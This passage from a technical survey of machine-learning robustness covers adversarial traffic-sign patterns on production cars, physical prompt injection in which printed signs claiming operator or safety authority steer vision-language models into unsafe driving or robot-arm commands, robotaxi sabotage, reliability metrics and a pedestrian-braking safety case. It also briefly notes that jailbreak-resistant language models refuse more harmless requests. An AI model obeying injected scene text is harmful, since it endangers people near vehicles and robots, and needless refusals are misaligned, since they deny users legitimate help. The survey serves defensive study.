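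Another probable reason is a design feature called spatial memorisation, which is common in commercial systems. Once the system has recognised a sign, it stores the sign and its location, so it does not need to recognise the sign again in every frame. This is useful to drivers, who need to know the speed limit after the sign has passed out of view.

Memory changes what counts as a successful attack. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames. If so, an attack that works in 84.8% of frames would nearly always win. With a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to prevent recognition in every frame, since one correct reading is enough to store it. An attacker who wants the car to register a false sign needs only one frame. If *d* is the chance that the system recognises the real sign in a frame despite the attack, *a* the chance that it recognises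 the false one, and *n* the number of frames during the approach, then:

$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden})=(1-d)^n,\qquad P(\text{false sign registers})=1-(1-a)^n$$

Suppose the car takes 20 frames as it approaches a sign. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames keeps it hidden for the whole approach only 12% of the time. An attack that produces a false sign in just 10% of frames gets the car to register it in 88% of approaches. These figures are calculated as if frames were independent, but neighbouring frames look much alike, and a real system may need several readings before it stores a sign. Accounting for either would make the numbers less extreme. Even so, the success rate per frame, which research usually reports, can still be badly misleading in either direction, and testers should measure success over whole approaches instead.

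### False signs on two production cars

Ma and colleagues designed patterns that look like advertisements or street art to most people but that a sign-recognition system identifies as traffic signs. An attacker doesn't have to touch a real sign, and could put the pattern on a billboard, the back of a lorry or a T-shirt.

The researchers tested the patterns on production cars from two leading brands, which they did not name. One pattern imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a "children crossing" sign. They drove past each one ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the pattern either ahead of the car or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the display. Before each run they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, because a sign stored on one run could otherwise appear on the next and be counted as a second success. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

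That is a very high rate for an attack designed without access to either car's software. However, the tests covered only two cars in good weather, and an attack counted as a success if a symbol lit up on a screen. If the car only displays the speed limit, the driver sees a wrong number but can still see the road. The attack is more serious if the car adjusts its speed to the signs it recognises. The researchers examined that danger only in simulation, where a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Three older attacks never made it stop, mainly because the software recognised them too late to affect the driving.

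The defences tested worked poorly. One program that looks for suspicious patches cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. Simple measures such as compressing or blurring the picture helped somewhat when applied strongly.

When the researchers showed pictures to 121 volunteers, only 21% thought the pattern was a real sign, so most people would not have noticed anything to report. But only 41% thought the picture likely to appear in daily life, so the patterns were more conspicuous than an attacker would want.

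### Written instructions in the scene

Some newer experimental vehicles and robots use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together and answers in words such as "brake" or "turn left". Designers hope the model's general knowledge will help it cope with novel inputs. But because the model can read signs, an attacker could try to influence it by putting up a sign of their own. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. According to UC Santa Cruz (2026), they thought of it as purely digital until recently.

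In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading written signs in view of two such models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller InternVL2.5 8B. An attack succeeded if the model gave the command the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, on recorded street pictures | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| Choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing | 72.8% | 66.4% |
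| Finding a police car from a drone | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle ahead | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign beside its path | 92.5% | 42.1% |

Without a sign, GPT-4o instructed the robot car to keep driving towards the obstacle 4.3% of the time, and InternVL did so 17.4% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o included the risk of a collision in its explanation but interpreted the sign as meaning it was safe to proceed. But hand-made signs often fail. The researchers used a program to search for effective signs, and the wording mattered more than the appearance.

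Both models are now old, and their successors may be harder to mislead. The experiment also does not show how cars on the road today would behave. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* says that such an attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet.

A test on a robot arm that sorts fruit and vegetables into baskets shows more clearly how much models differ in vulnerability. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put 20 different printed notes on the table and asked three models to plan the arm's next move from a photograph. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day had no effect on any of the models.

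The researchers split each success rate into how often the model's explanation mentioned the note and how often the attack succeeded when it did. For GPT-4o these were 35.1% and 76.7%, giving an overall success rate of 27%. For Qwen they were 24.2% and 20.7%, so Qwen was safer mostly because it rejected the notes it mentioned. Notes that only labelled a basket never worked. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator or a safety rule were the most effective, with success rates of 57% to 80% on GPT-4o and Gemini.

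Defences worked much better here than against the false road signs. Telling the model to ignore any text in the scene reduced the rates to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. Covering all detected text before the model received the picture brought every rate to zero.

Covering the text is an easy choice for the arm because it had no need to read anything. On a street, the same defence would hide signs for a closed road or a diversion. Burbano and colleagues also reject accepting instructions only from known people, since a car in public has to respond to strangers such as a worker directing traffic. They think the machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation.

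*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a filter that assesses whether text is relevant to the task, demonstrated on a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. Without the filter, the arm moved a toy despite a handwritten warning that the paint was wet, and refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". With the filter, it handled both cases correctly. These two demonstrations don't establish a success rate, and neither included an attacker's false warning that was relevant to the task. That case is harder, and the false safety notices in the sorting test were of this kind.

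### Traffic cones

In the summer of 2023, people in San Francisco sabotaged driverless taxis without knowing anything about the models inside. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group campaigning against the expansion of the services, found that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet disabled the car. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The local broadcaster KQED counted dozens of incidents over a few months. The Californian news site LAist asked Waymo and Cruise, the two companies running the taxis, why a cone had this effect, but neither answered.

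The cone is an adversarial input, but the car may not have misclassified anything. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a car with an unexplained object on its bonnet, and the protesters had found an easy way to trigger it. Adversarial training would not help. Making the car drive on regardless would be unwise, since the next object might be a person. A company can send staff more quickly to remove cones, but as with San Francisco's dark traffic lights, that works only while few cars need help at once.

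### How much these attacks matter

The cones support the usual argument that altered signs aren't much of a worry because vandals have easier means. Anyone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can take down the stop sign. If 1,000 vehicles pass each day and 20 of them run software that a certain sticker can fool, removing the sign endangers people in all 1,000, while the sticker affects only 20 and someone has to design it first.

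This argument is good for vandals today but weaker for the future. If half the vehicles ran the vulnerable software, the sticker would affect 500 a day. A missing stop sign is also conspicuous, so somebody is likely to report it, whereas stickers that look like graffiti could stay up for weeks. An attacker may also want to harm only one company's cars, and removing a sign would not single them out.

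A second argument is that a car need not rely on its camera alone. If its map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can still stop when an attacker hides the sign. Maps are less useful against false signs, because a car can't ignore every sign that its map lacks. Some, such as temporary speed limits at roadworks, are real. Radar and lidar add little in either case, since signs differ mostly in what is printed on a flat surface, but they could limit the consequences of an attack. A car whose lidar detects an obstacle ahead should brake regardless of what a written sign says. The robot car in Burbano and colleagues' experiment had no such independent check.

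Those who take the threat more seriously point out that the cars in a fleet share their flaws, as Waymo's did, and that people with no technical knowledge can print copies of a pattern that works. Somebody still has to put up each copy, so the attack cannot spread like a computer virus. The company can also correct a shared flaw in every car at once if it has a correction, but judging by the defences that Ma and colleagues tested, it might not have one for false signs.

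They also argue that attacks improve, which has been true since 2017. The first sticker attacks required full knowledge of the classifier and pictures cropped by hand. Eight years later, a team with no access to the cars' software could make two production systems display false signs almost every time. These experiments have not shown that a wrong symbol on a production car's display can cause a dangerous manoeuvre on a real road. A manufacturer can test this on a closed track with the full system running, including its maps and other sensors.

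## All conditions at once: 500 models measured on five properties

Researchers usually test a model against one kind of difficult input at a time, so the developers of a classifier that resists attacks may not know how it copes with a new camera. A team at Stanford University put the same models through several kinds of test. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, scored 521 image classifiers on accuracy on clean inputs, robustness to distribution shift, robustness to attack, calibration and out-of-distribution detection. They took 234 of the models from WILDS, a public benchmark, and trained the other 287 themselves, on three practical tasks:

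| Data | Task | Difference between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a wildlife camera's photograph (182 categories) | Different cameras |
| FMoW | Identify land use in a satellite picture (62 categories) | Pictures from later years |
| Camelyon17 | Detect breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes | Different hospitals |

The models are old by the standards of late 2026. Many are networks like ResNet-50, and the large pretrained ones date from 2022 or earlier. The scores are therefore less useful now than the scoring method and the questions it raises.

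### Five scores

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. If *p* is the share of pictures a model classifies correctly, the scores for accuracy, shift and attack are:

$$s_{\text{clean}}=p_{\text{clean}},\qquad s_{\text{shift}}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{p_i}{p_{\text{clean}}},\qquad s_{\text{attack}}=\frac{p_{\text{attack}}}{p_{\text{clean}}}$$

Two of the three shifts are real, such as data from two new hospitals, and the third uses mild ImageNet-C corruptions. The shift score therefore mixes novel inputs with noisy ones. The attack score uses AutoAttack, with changes limited to 3 brightness levels out of 255.

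Dividing accuracy under a shift by clean accuracy separates robustness from general skill, but it can favour the worse model. A model that falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.9, while one that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8.

Calibration needs a different calculation. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts a model's *n* answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

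$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b)-\text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95% and gets 51 right (85%), then gives 40 answers with an average confidence of 60% and gets 26 right (65%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Corso and colleagues divide the ECE by 0.5 and subtract the result from 1, which gives a score of 0.84. They average this score over the clean and shifted data.

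A model with a perfect ECE can still be dangerously overconfident in some conditions. If a pedestrian detector always gives 90% confidence and is right 98% of the time by day and 82% by night, its ECE on an equal mix of the two is zero, but its confidence at night is 8 percentage points too high.

The fifth score uses AUROC. A detector gives each input a familiarity score *S*, and the system accepts inputs above a threshold. Lowering the threshold accepts more familiar inputs but also more unfamiliar ones. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and AUROC is the area under it:

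$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 \text{TPR}\;d(\text{FPR})=P\big(S(x_{\text{familiar}})>S(x_{\text{unfamiliar}})\big)$$

TPR is the share of familiar inputs accepted, and FPR is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted. The second form ignores ties. If three familiar pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar picture scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83.

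### Flagging an unfamiliar input

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence:

1. The network produces a raw score for each category.
2. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
3. The detector takes the largest probability as the familiarity score.
4. It flags the input if this falls below a threshold, which developers often set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

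Softmax has a serious weakness here, because it depends only on the differences between raw scores. Suppose a familiar picture gets raw scores of 10, 2 and 1, and an unfamiliar one gets 1, −7 and −8. The unfamiliar picture is a much worse match for every category, but the differences between its scores are the same, so both pictures get a confidence above 99.9%.

This loss of information affects real detectors. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors built on models that link pictures with text. When the familiar data were photographs of birds, a detector using confidence accepted 23% of unfamiliar pictures, while one using the largest raw score accepted 2%. Confidence did better when the familiar data were ImageNet's thousand categories, so neither score is always better.

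Another approach measures distance from the training data. *Position* (2026) describes a popular version, which works as follows:

1. The network processes the training pictures, and a program records the values, or features, in one of its layers.
2. For each category *c*, the program calculates the average features μ_c. It also calculates Σ, which describes how features vary within categories.
3. For a new picture with features *z*, it finds the distance to the nearest category:

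$$D(x)=\min_c\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)}$$

4. It flags the picture if *D* exceeds a threshold.

Σ adjusts for features that naturally vary a lot. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 10, a difference of 5 is unusual for the first but ordinary for the second. Distance fails to detect a new object when the network gives it nearly the same features as a familiar one, as happened with many of the pictures in Dietterich's experiment.

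Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, compare detectors that treat ImageNet as familiar and four other picture collections as unfamiliar:

| Detector | AUROC | Unfamiliar pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.816 | 69.6% |
| Distance to the nearest training pictures | 0.910 | 42.2% |
| "Energy", which combines all the raw scores | 0.915 | 39.9% |

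The last column assumes a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures. Energy does as well as distance, which suggests that the problem is softmax, not the use of the classifier's outputs.

Detectors that also use text do better. One of them, SUPREME, reached an average AUROC of 0.955 on the same four collections and accepted 20.3% of the unfamiliar pictures. Xu and colleagues' own method compares each picture with words for things outside the known categories. They report that it cut the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted by 3.47% compared with existing methods, and by 2.09% on a harder benchmark where those pictures are more like the familiar ones. The same threshold rejects one familiar picture in twenty, so a car's camera taking 30 pictures a second would raise more than one false alarm a second unless other software filtered them.

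A good benchmark result may not carry over to another use. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on 17 sets of familiar data, and the ranking changed repeatedly. Every detector failed badly on at least one set. Even the detector with the best worst-case result accepted 89% of unfamiliar pictures on its hardest data set. Outside photography, *MOOD* (2026) reports that detectors performed near chance on models that predict the properties of materials.

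The detection score in the Stanford experiments came from a much easier test. The unfamiliar inputs for a wildlife model included satellite pictures, microscope slides and random noise, so a high score is weak evidence that the model would flag an animal species it had never seen.

### Independent properties and shared improvements

Corso and colleagues found that most pairs of scores were only weakly related. For most pairs, *R*², the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other explains, was below 0.2. The main exception was calibration and robustness to shift, which rose together on all three tasks. A developer who selects a model for accuracy alone therefore learns little about its other properties.

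The paper's claim of "almost no intrinsic correlation" is slightly too strong, because an *R*² of 0.2 corresponds to a moderate correlation of about 0.45. The attack score also uses only 128 pictures per model. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, chance could move the measured accuracy by about nine points either way, and noise of this size can hide a real relationship.

Several methods nevertheless improved more than one property:

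- An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several models. Ensembles improved everything except out-of-distribution detection, and the best one beat the best ordinary model by 0.12 in the combined score, on average across the tasks.
- Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large general collection and training it further on the task. It gained about 0.08, mostly through better robustness to shift, calibration and detection. On the cancer task, however, the fine-tuned models were less resistant to attack.
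- Data augmentation, including AugMix, also gained about 0.08.

Comparing the best model in each group favours methods with more attempts, so the exact gains matter less than their direction.

Corso and colleagues also credit additional training data, but the data they added consisted of altered copies and unlabelled pictures, and the benefit of unlabelled pictures varied by task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on larger data sets. It compared 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities. Models trained on a larger version of ImageNet were more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to corruption. But among transformers, a common modern design, the share of accuracy kept under attack fell from 21% to 17%.

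Corso and colleagues subtracted each group's average score from its members' scores before calculating the correlations, so the low correlations describe differences between models built in similar ways. Changing the method can still improve several properties together. For example, if every ensemble is both more accurate and better calibrated than every ordinary model, the subtraction removes that entire pattern.

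### When resisting attacks harms other robustness

Adversarial training was the only method that consistently and substantially improved resistance to attack. It reduced accuracy and robustness to shift on iWildCam, but Corso and colleagues found no consistent effect on robustness to shift in the other two tasks.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, offer an explanation. Suppose a model predicts a number from a feature of the object, *x*₁, and a feature of the background, *x*₂, which are always equal in the training data. Weights of 1 and 0 give exactly the same predictions as weights of ½ and ½. If an attacker can make a change of total length ε, the largest effect on the prediction is:

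$$\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$$

This is ε for the model that uses only the object, but about 0.71ε for the model that uses both the object and the background, because the attacker has to divide the change between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that relies partly on the background, which fails when the background changes.

If the limit applies to each feature separately, as with the usual limit on pixel values, the attacker's largest effect is ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂|). This equals ε for both models, so using the background gives no advantage. The background does help if it varies on a larger scale. For example, when *x*₂ is always twice *x*₁, a weight of ½ on the background alone gives the same predictions and halves the attacker's largest effect.

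Moayeri and colleagues tested this with 20 adversarially trained networks. When they replaced the backgrounds of pictures with ones from other categories, nine of the ten networks trained against a limit on total length lost more accuracy than an ordinary network, as did five of the ten trained against a limit on each value. One network lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while its ordinary counterpart lost 9.7%. On ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained networks kept about the same share of their clean accuracy as ordinary ones. Blur damages both the object and the background, but the object still appears with its usual background.

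Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that adversarial training with a limit on the change to each input value can instead improve robustness to distribution shift when the misleading link is moderately strong. When the link is very strong, the training can still help if the object is easier to learn than the background. Their evidence comes from linear models and artificial data, and they acknowledge that it is hard to measure how learnable such features are in real pictures.

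Most of these results are compatible because "robustness to shift" covers several things. Hesse and colleagues tested it with sketches, silhouettes and pictures in unusual styles, which remove familiar textures. Adversarially trained models rely more on shape, and they kept 63% of their accuracy on these pictures, compared with 60% for ordinary models. They may do worse when the background changes. The effect could be close to zero when averaged over both kinds of shift, which would be consistent with Hesse and colleagues finding no significant correlation between resistance to attack and either of their other measures of robustness.

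The two large comparisons conflict more directly on accuracy. Corso and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between clean accuracy and resistance to attack, while Hesse and colleagues found a positive one. The difference in method may explain this. Larger models and better training can raise both scores across a collection, even if a developer choosing among similar models must trade some of one for the other. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues concerns the best possible classifier for a particular task, so neither correlation can confirm or refute it.

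*Beyond Accuracy* reports that the modern training recipes A1, A2 and A3, which do not use adversarial training, raised the share of accuracy that survived attack from 12% to as much as 47%, while the share that survived corruption fell from 50% to 6% or less. The gain under attack needs a separate check, because a gain that large without adversarial training could mean that the attack could not get useful gradients from the networks. Hesse and colleagues say that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions overall.

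### An average or a minimum

Corso and colleagues combine the five scores in a weighted average, with equal weights in all their experiments. Consider two models:

| | Clean | Shift | Calibration | Detection | Attack | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Models A and B have the same average score. Under attack, however, model B keeps a tenth of its accuracy and gets less than 10% of pictures right, while model A gets 56% right. A safety engineer would probably reject B for a camera on a public road but might prefer it for a sorting machine in a locked factory.

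The best argument for an average is that it can represent expected harm. If engineers know how often each condition occurs and how much damage an error does there, they can weight the error rates accordingly, so a rare condition rightly counts for little. An average also rises when any property improves, whereas model B's minimum rises only if its attack score does, and that score is based on the fewest test pictures.

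But the frequencies are often unknown, and an attacker can change them. Once people learn that a pattern on a jacket defeats a detector, attacks that were one in a million may become common. Good calibration doesn't protect a pedestrian whom the detector misses for this reason. The same objection applies within the shift score, which Corso and colleagues averaged over three shifts because they wanted the best models to do well on all of them. Using the worst of the three results would have served that purpose better, because a model that keeps all its accuracy on two shifts and 40% on the third still averages 0.8.

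Taking the minimum of the raw scores can also mislead, because the scales differ and the lowest score may not mark the most dangerous weakness. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, while a classifier that fails under every attack gets 0. On Camelyon17, the researchers also rescaled accuracy so that 70% counts as 0, which turns 91% into 0.7.

Setting a separate minimum for each property avoids this, and engineers can then use a weighted average to choose among the models that pass. Someone has to decide what is good enough for a particular use. Corso and colleagues set no such thresholds, since acceptable failure rates vary so much between fields such as aviation and medicine.

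Later rankings have the same weakness. Hesse and colleagues score each model against the average model on each quality, so a model can score well while performing poorly if the average is also poor. Their top model is 88% accurate on clean images but keeps only 21% of that accuracy under attack.

### Language models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of comparison to 121 language models, with 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. Newer models have since replaced many of those models.

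Resistance to adversarial wording correlated with robustness to unusual styles of text at 0.75, a much stronger relation than those Corso and colleagues found between image scores. General ability probably explains part of this correlation, because the models ranged from very small to among the most capable then available, both tests measure accuracy on language tasks, and the researchers did not divide the scores by accuracy on ordinary text or subtract group averages.

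Other properties conflicted. Models that better resisted *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training, tended to refuse more harmless requests (the correlation between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests was −0.39). A comparison of image classifiers would not have shown this tradeoff, because classifiers usually cannot refuse. Privacy had little relation to most other properties.

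The overall ranking also depended on the weights. Deniz and colleagues tried six sets of weights, reflecting the priorities of users such as a hospital or a programming assistant, and 27% of the pairwise orderings among the top 15 models reversed between sets. GPT-4o moved by up to 13 places. Its successor, GPT-5, scored 3.8 points higher overall with equal weights but 21.7 points lower on privacy, a drop that a hospital looking only at the total would have missed.

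## A published safety argument for automatic pedestrian braking

Corso and colleagues scored hundreds of models without deciding what score would be good enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so writing one requires deciding what is good enough. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers, a group of Swedish companies and researchers, warn against using it in a real car.

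They followed a method from the University of York called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Start from the hazards of the whole system and decide which safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
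2. Translate these into measurable requirements on the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train a model and record the reasons for each choice.
5. Test the model on data that played no part in its development.
6. Install it in the complete system and test it there.

Each stage ends with a diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims and links these to evidence. If a test fails, the developers may have to return to any earlier stage. For SMIRK, the method called for 34 items, from the list of requirements to the test results.

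### From hazards to numbers

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car will reach in under four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. If it finds one and further checks agree, the car brakes as hard as it can.

Borg and colleagues kept the operating domain very small. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, clean sensors, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

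They identified two hazards. SMIRK might fail to brake for a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for something else, which they call *ghost braking*. They judged that this could also be fatal and that the driver could not prevent it.

One system requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" led to a requirement to identify pedestrians, and the "only if" led to a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

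The team used these to write six performance requirements with numerical limits. The first, 93% accuracy, comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team concluded from experiments that the figure suited SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

Four robustness requirements have no numerical targets of their own. Within 50 metres, the component must perform as required throughout the operating domain and must identify pedestrians regardless of their upright pose, size or appearance.

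### Eight figures and five shapes

The simulator has eight human figures. Each walked or ran through 616 scenarios that varied its speed, direction and distance from the car. Five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, represented objects that should not trigger the brakes.

No figure appears in more than one data set. The detector trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, along with some empty scenes and a few pictures of cylinders. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the final test, which used a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. This is a much better test than new pictures of the same three people would have been.

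### A second model with a veto

SMIRK's "safety cage" is mainly a second neural network, an autoencoder. It compresses the part of the picture where the detector found a pedestrian by about 97%, then rebuilds it. Because it practised on the training pictures, it rebuilds similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects the detection if the average squared difference between the original values *x* and the rebuilt values *x′* is too large:

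$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)^2>0.004$$

Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian once can prevent it from ever braking for that person. The developers switched off the autoencoder for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people.

These are the results of the final test for the first four performance requirements:

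| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK easily met the other two requirements. Its largest error in locating a pedestrian was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and it could process well over the required ten images a second.

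The detector alone produced too many false detections. The cage corrected this by rejecting every cube and pyramid that the detector had classified as a person. But it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, which raised the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, a distance that a car at 70 km/h covers in 2.6 seconds.

As a result, the complete system fails the fourth requirement as written. The specification allows at most 1% of five-image runs to fail, but Borg and colleagues judged the results against a limit of 3% and so concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

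Accepting more misses to prevent ghost braking might make sense on a busy road, where another vehicle could hit the braking car from behind, but SMIRK's operating domain has no other traffic. The counts exaggerate the cage's drawbacks, however, because 96% of the test images within 80 metres contain a pedestrian, and a car on a real road would meet other objects much more often.

### The construction worker

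The cage affected the three test figures very differently. These counts cover all distances:

| Figure | Missed by detector alone | Missed with safety cage | Miss rate with cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 3.8% |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 6.4% |

Borg and colleagues label the first two rows "female" and "male", but each contains only one figure. Two of the three training figures were men, so the worker's sex is unlikely to explain the difference. The autoencoder more likely reconstructed him badly because nobody in the training pictures wore work clothes.

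The team examined the child separately and found that SMIRK met the requirements, because most of those misses were more than 80 metres away. They did not report the same check for the worker, but his miss rate can be estimated from their figures. Nearly all of the 2,600 images in which SMIRK missed him showed him within 50 metres. If he appears in a third of the pedestrian images at that distance, or about 29,000 images, SMIRK missed him in 9% of them. That is above the 7% limit, and under the robustness requirements a pedestrian's appearance must not matter.

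Tests of the whole simulated car did not reveal this problem. The team ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a plain shape, and it also passed repeat tests with small random changes.

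The worker appeared in only four of these scenarios and their four repeats. Even if SMIRK failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters, it would still have a 47% chance (0.91⁸) of braking in all eight, so the tests had only about an even chance of exposing the fault.

### What the argument covers

The evidence is strongest for clean inputs, which make up almost all of the operating domain. Even on these inputs, SMIRK missed 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the camera's view.

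The domain excludes bad weather and dirty sensors, so most noisy inputs fall outside it. That limit is legitimate, but the system then needs to detect when it has left the domain. An early version of the autoencoder examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. It could not pick out plain shapes, so the team changed it to examine only the area around a detected pedestrian. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, the detector finds nobody and the cage has nothing to check.

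For novel inputs, the argument relies on the cage. When the cage rejects an object, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. This is the right response to an unfamiliar box, but SMIRK would also fail to brake for a person if the cage rejected them because of unfamiliar clothes.

The argument leaves out adversarial inputs because ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard the team followed, excludes deliberate attacks. This omission matters because *Dynamic Deception* (2026) reports that a printed pattern fooled YOLOv5, though a lone pedestrian wearing it never made a simulated car stop. AMLAS can cover attacks, since Hawkins and colleagues count a security requirement as a safety requirement if it affects how dangerous the model's output can be. A requirement to withstand a jacket that hides its wearer from an emergency brake would qualify.

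The simulator limits all this evidence. Apart from drifting clouds, almost nothing in the scenes changes unless scripted, so the tests don't show whether the detector would ignore a deer, a bush or a road sign. Every human figure has the same radar signature, and all the plain shapes share a simpler one. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators. The 158,066 test images within 80 metres also show only three people, which is a small sample for judging whether appearance matters.

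### Redundancy and shared failures

Designers often respond to a high miss rate by adding components. If each detector misses 3% of pedestrians, their errors are independent, and the car brakes when any detector finds a pedestrian, then the chance that all *n* detectors miss is 0.03ⁿ. This is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ with five detectors and 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one in a billion, with six.

Now suppose that in one encounter in a thousand, a fog bank blinds every detector at once. If *s* is the probability of this shared failure, then:

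$$P(\text{all miss})=s+(1-s)\,0.03^{n}$$

| Detectors | Misses if fully independent | Misses with shared fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 32 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 530 |
| 3 | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 970 |
| 6 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

When the fog is included, all six detectors miss together more than a million times as often as the independent calculation predicts, and the last three barely reduce the miss rate. For six detectors to reach a miss rate of one in a billion, the shared failure would have to be rarer than about one in 3.7 billion encounters.

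Fog is only one possible cause of shared failures. Detectors trained on the same three people could also all miss the same construction worker. Once a system has a few cameras, adding a sensor that fails for different reasons, such as radar, therefore helps more than adding another camera. Hawkins and colleagues allow a lighter requirement on a learned component when other parts of the system provide redundancy, but the calculation justifies this only if the component and those parts mostly fail separately.

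Extra detectors also add false alarms. If each one gives a false alarm in 0.1% of images and any of them can trigger the brakes, a system with six detectors will brake falsely in about 0.6% of images.

SMIRK uses the opposite rule and brakes only when the radar, the detector and the cage all agree. This reduces ghost braking, but each additional check, including the cage, can only add missed pedestrians. If three independent checks each wrongly reject 3% of pedestrians, the system misses 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%.

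### A requirement for each kind of input

A tester cannot tell from "whatever their appearance" how many outfits to test. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give a more precise example for a car that must recognise stop signs. The car has to detect a sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The model must also maintain a required precision score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare and damage, and with up to half of the sign hidden. They suggest increasing the fog until the model fails, then comparing that level with the worst fog expected in use. Testers could still disagree about what counts as "high" fog, so the requirement should give visibility in metres.

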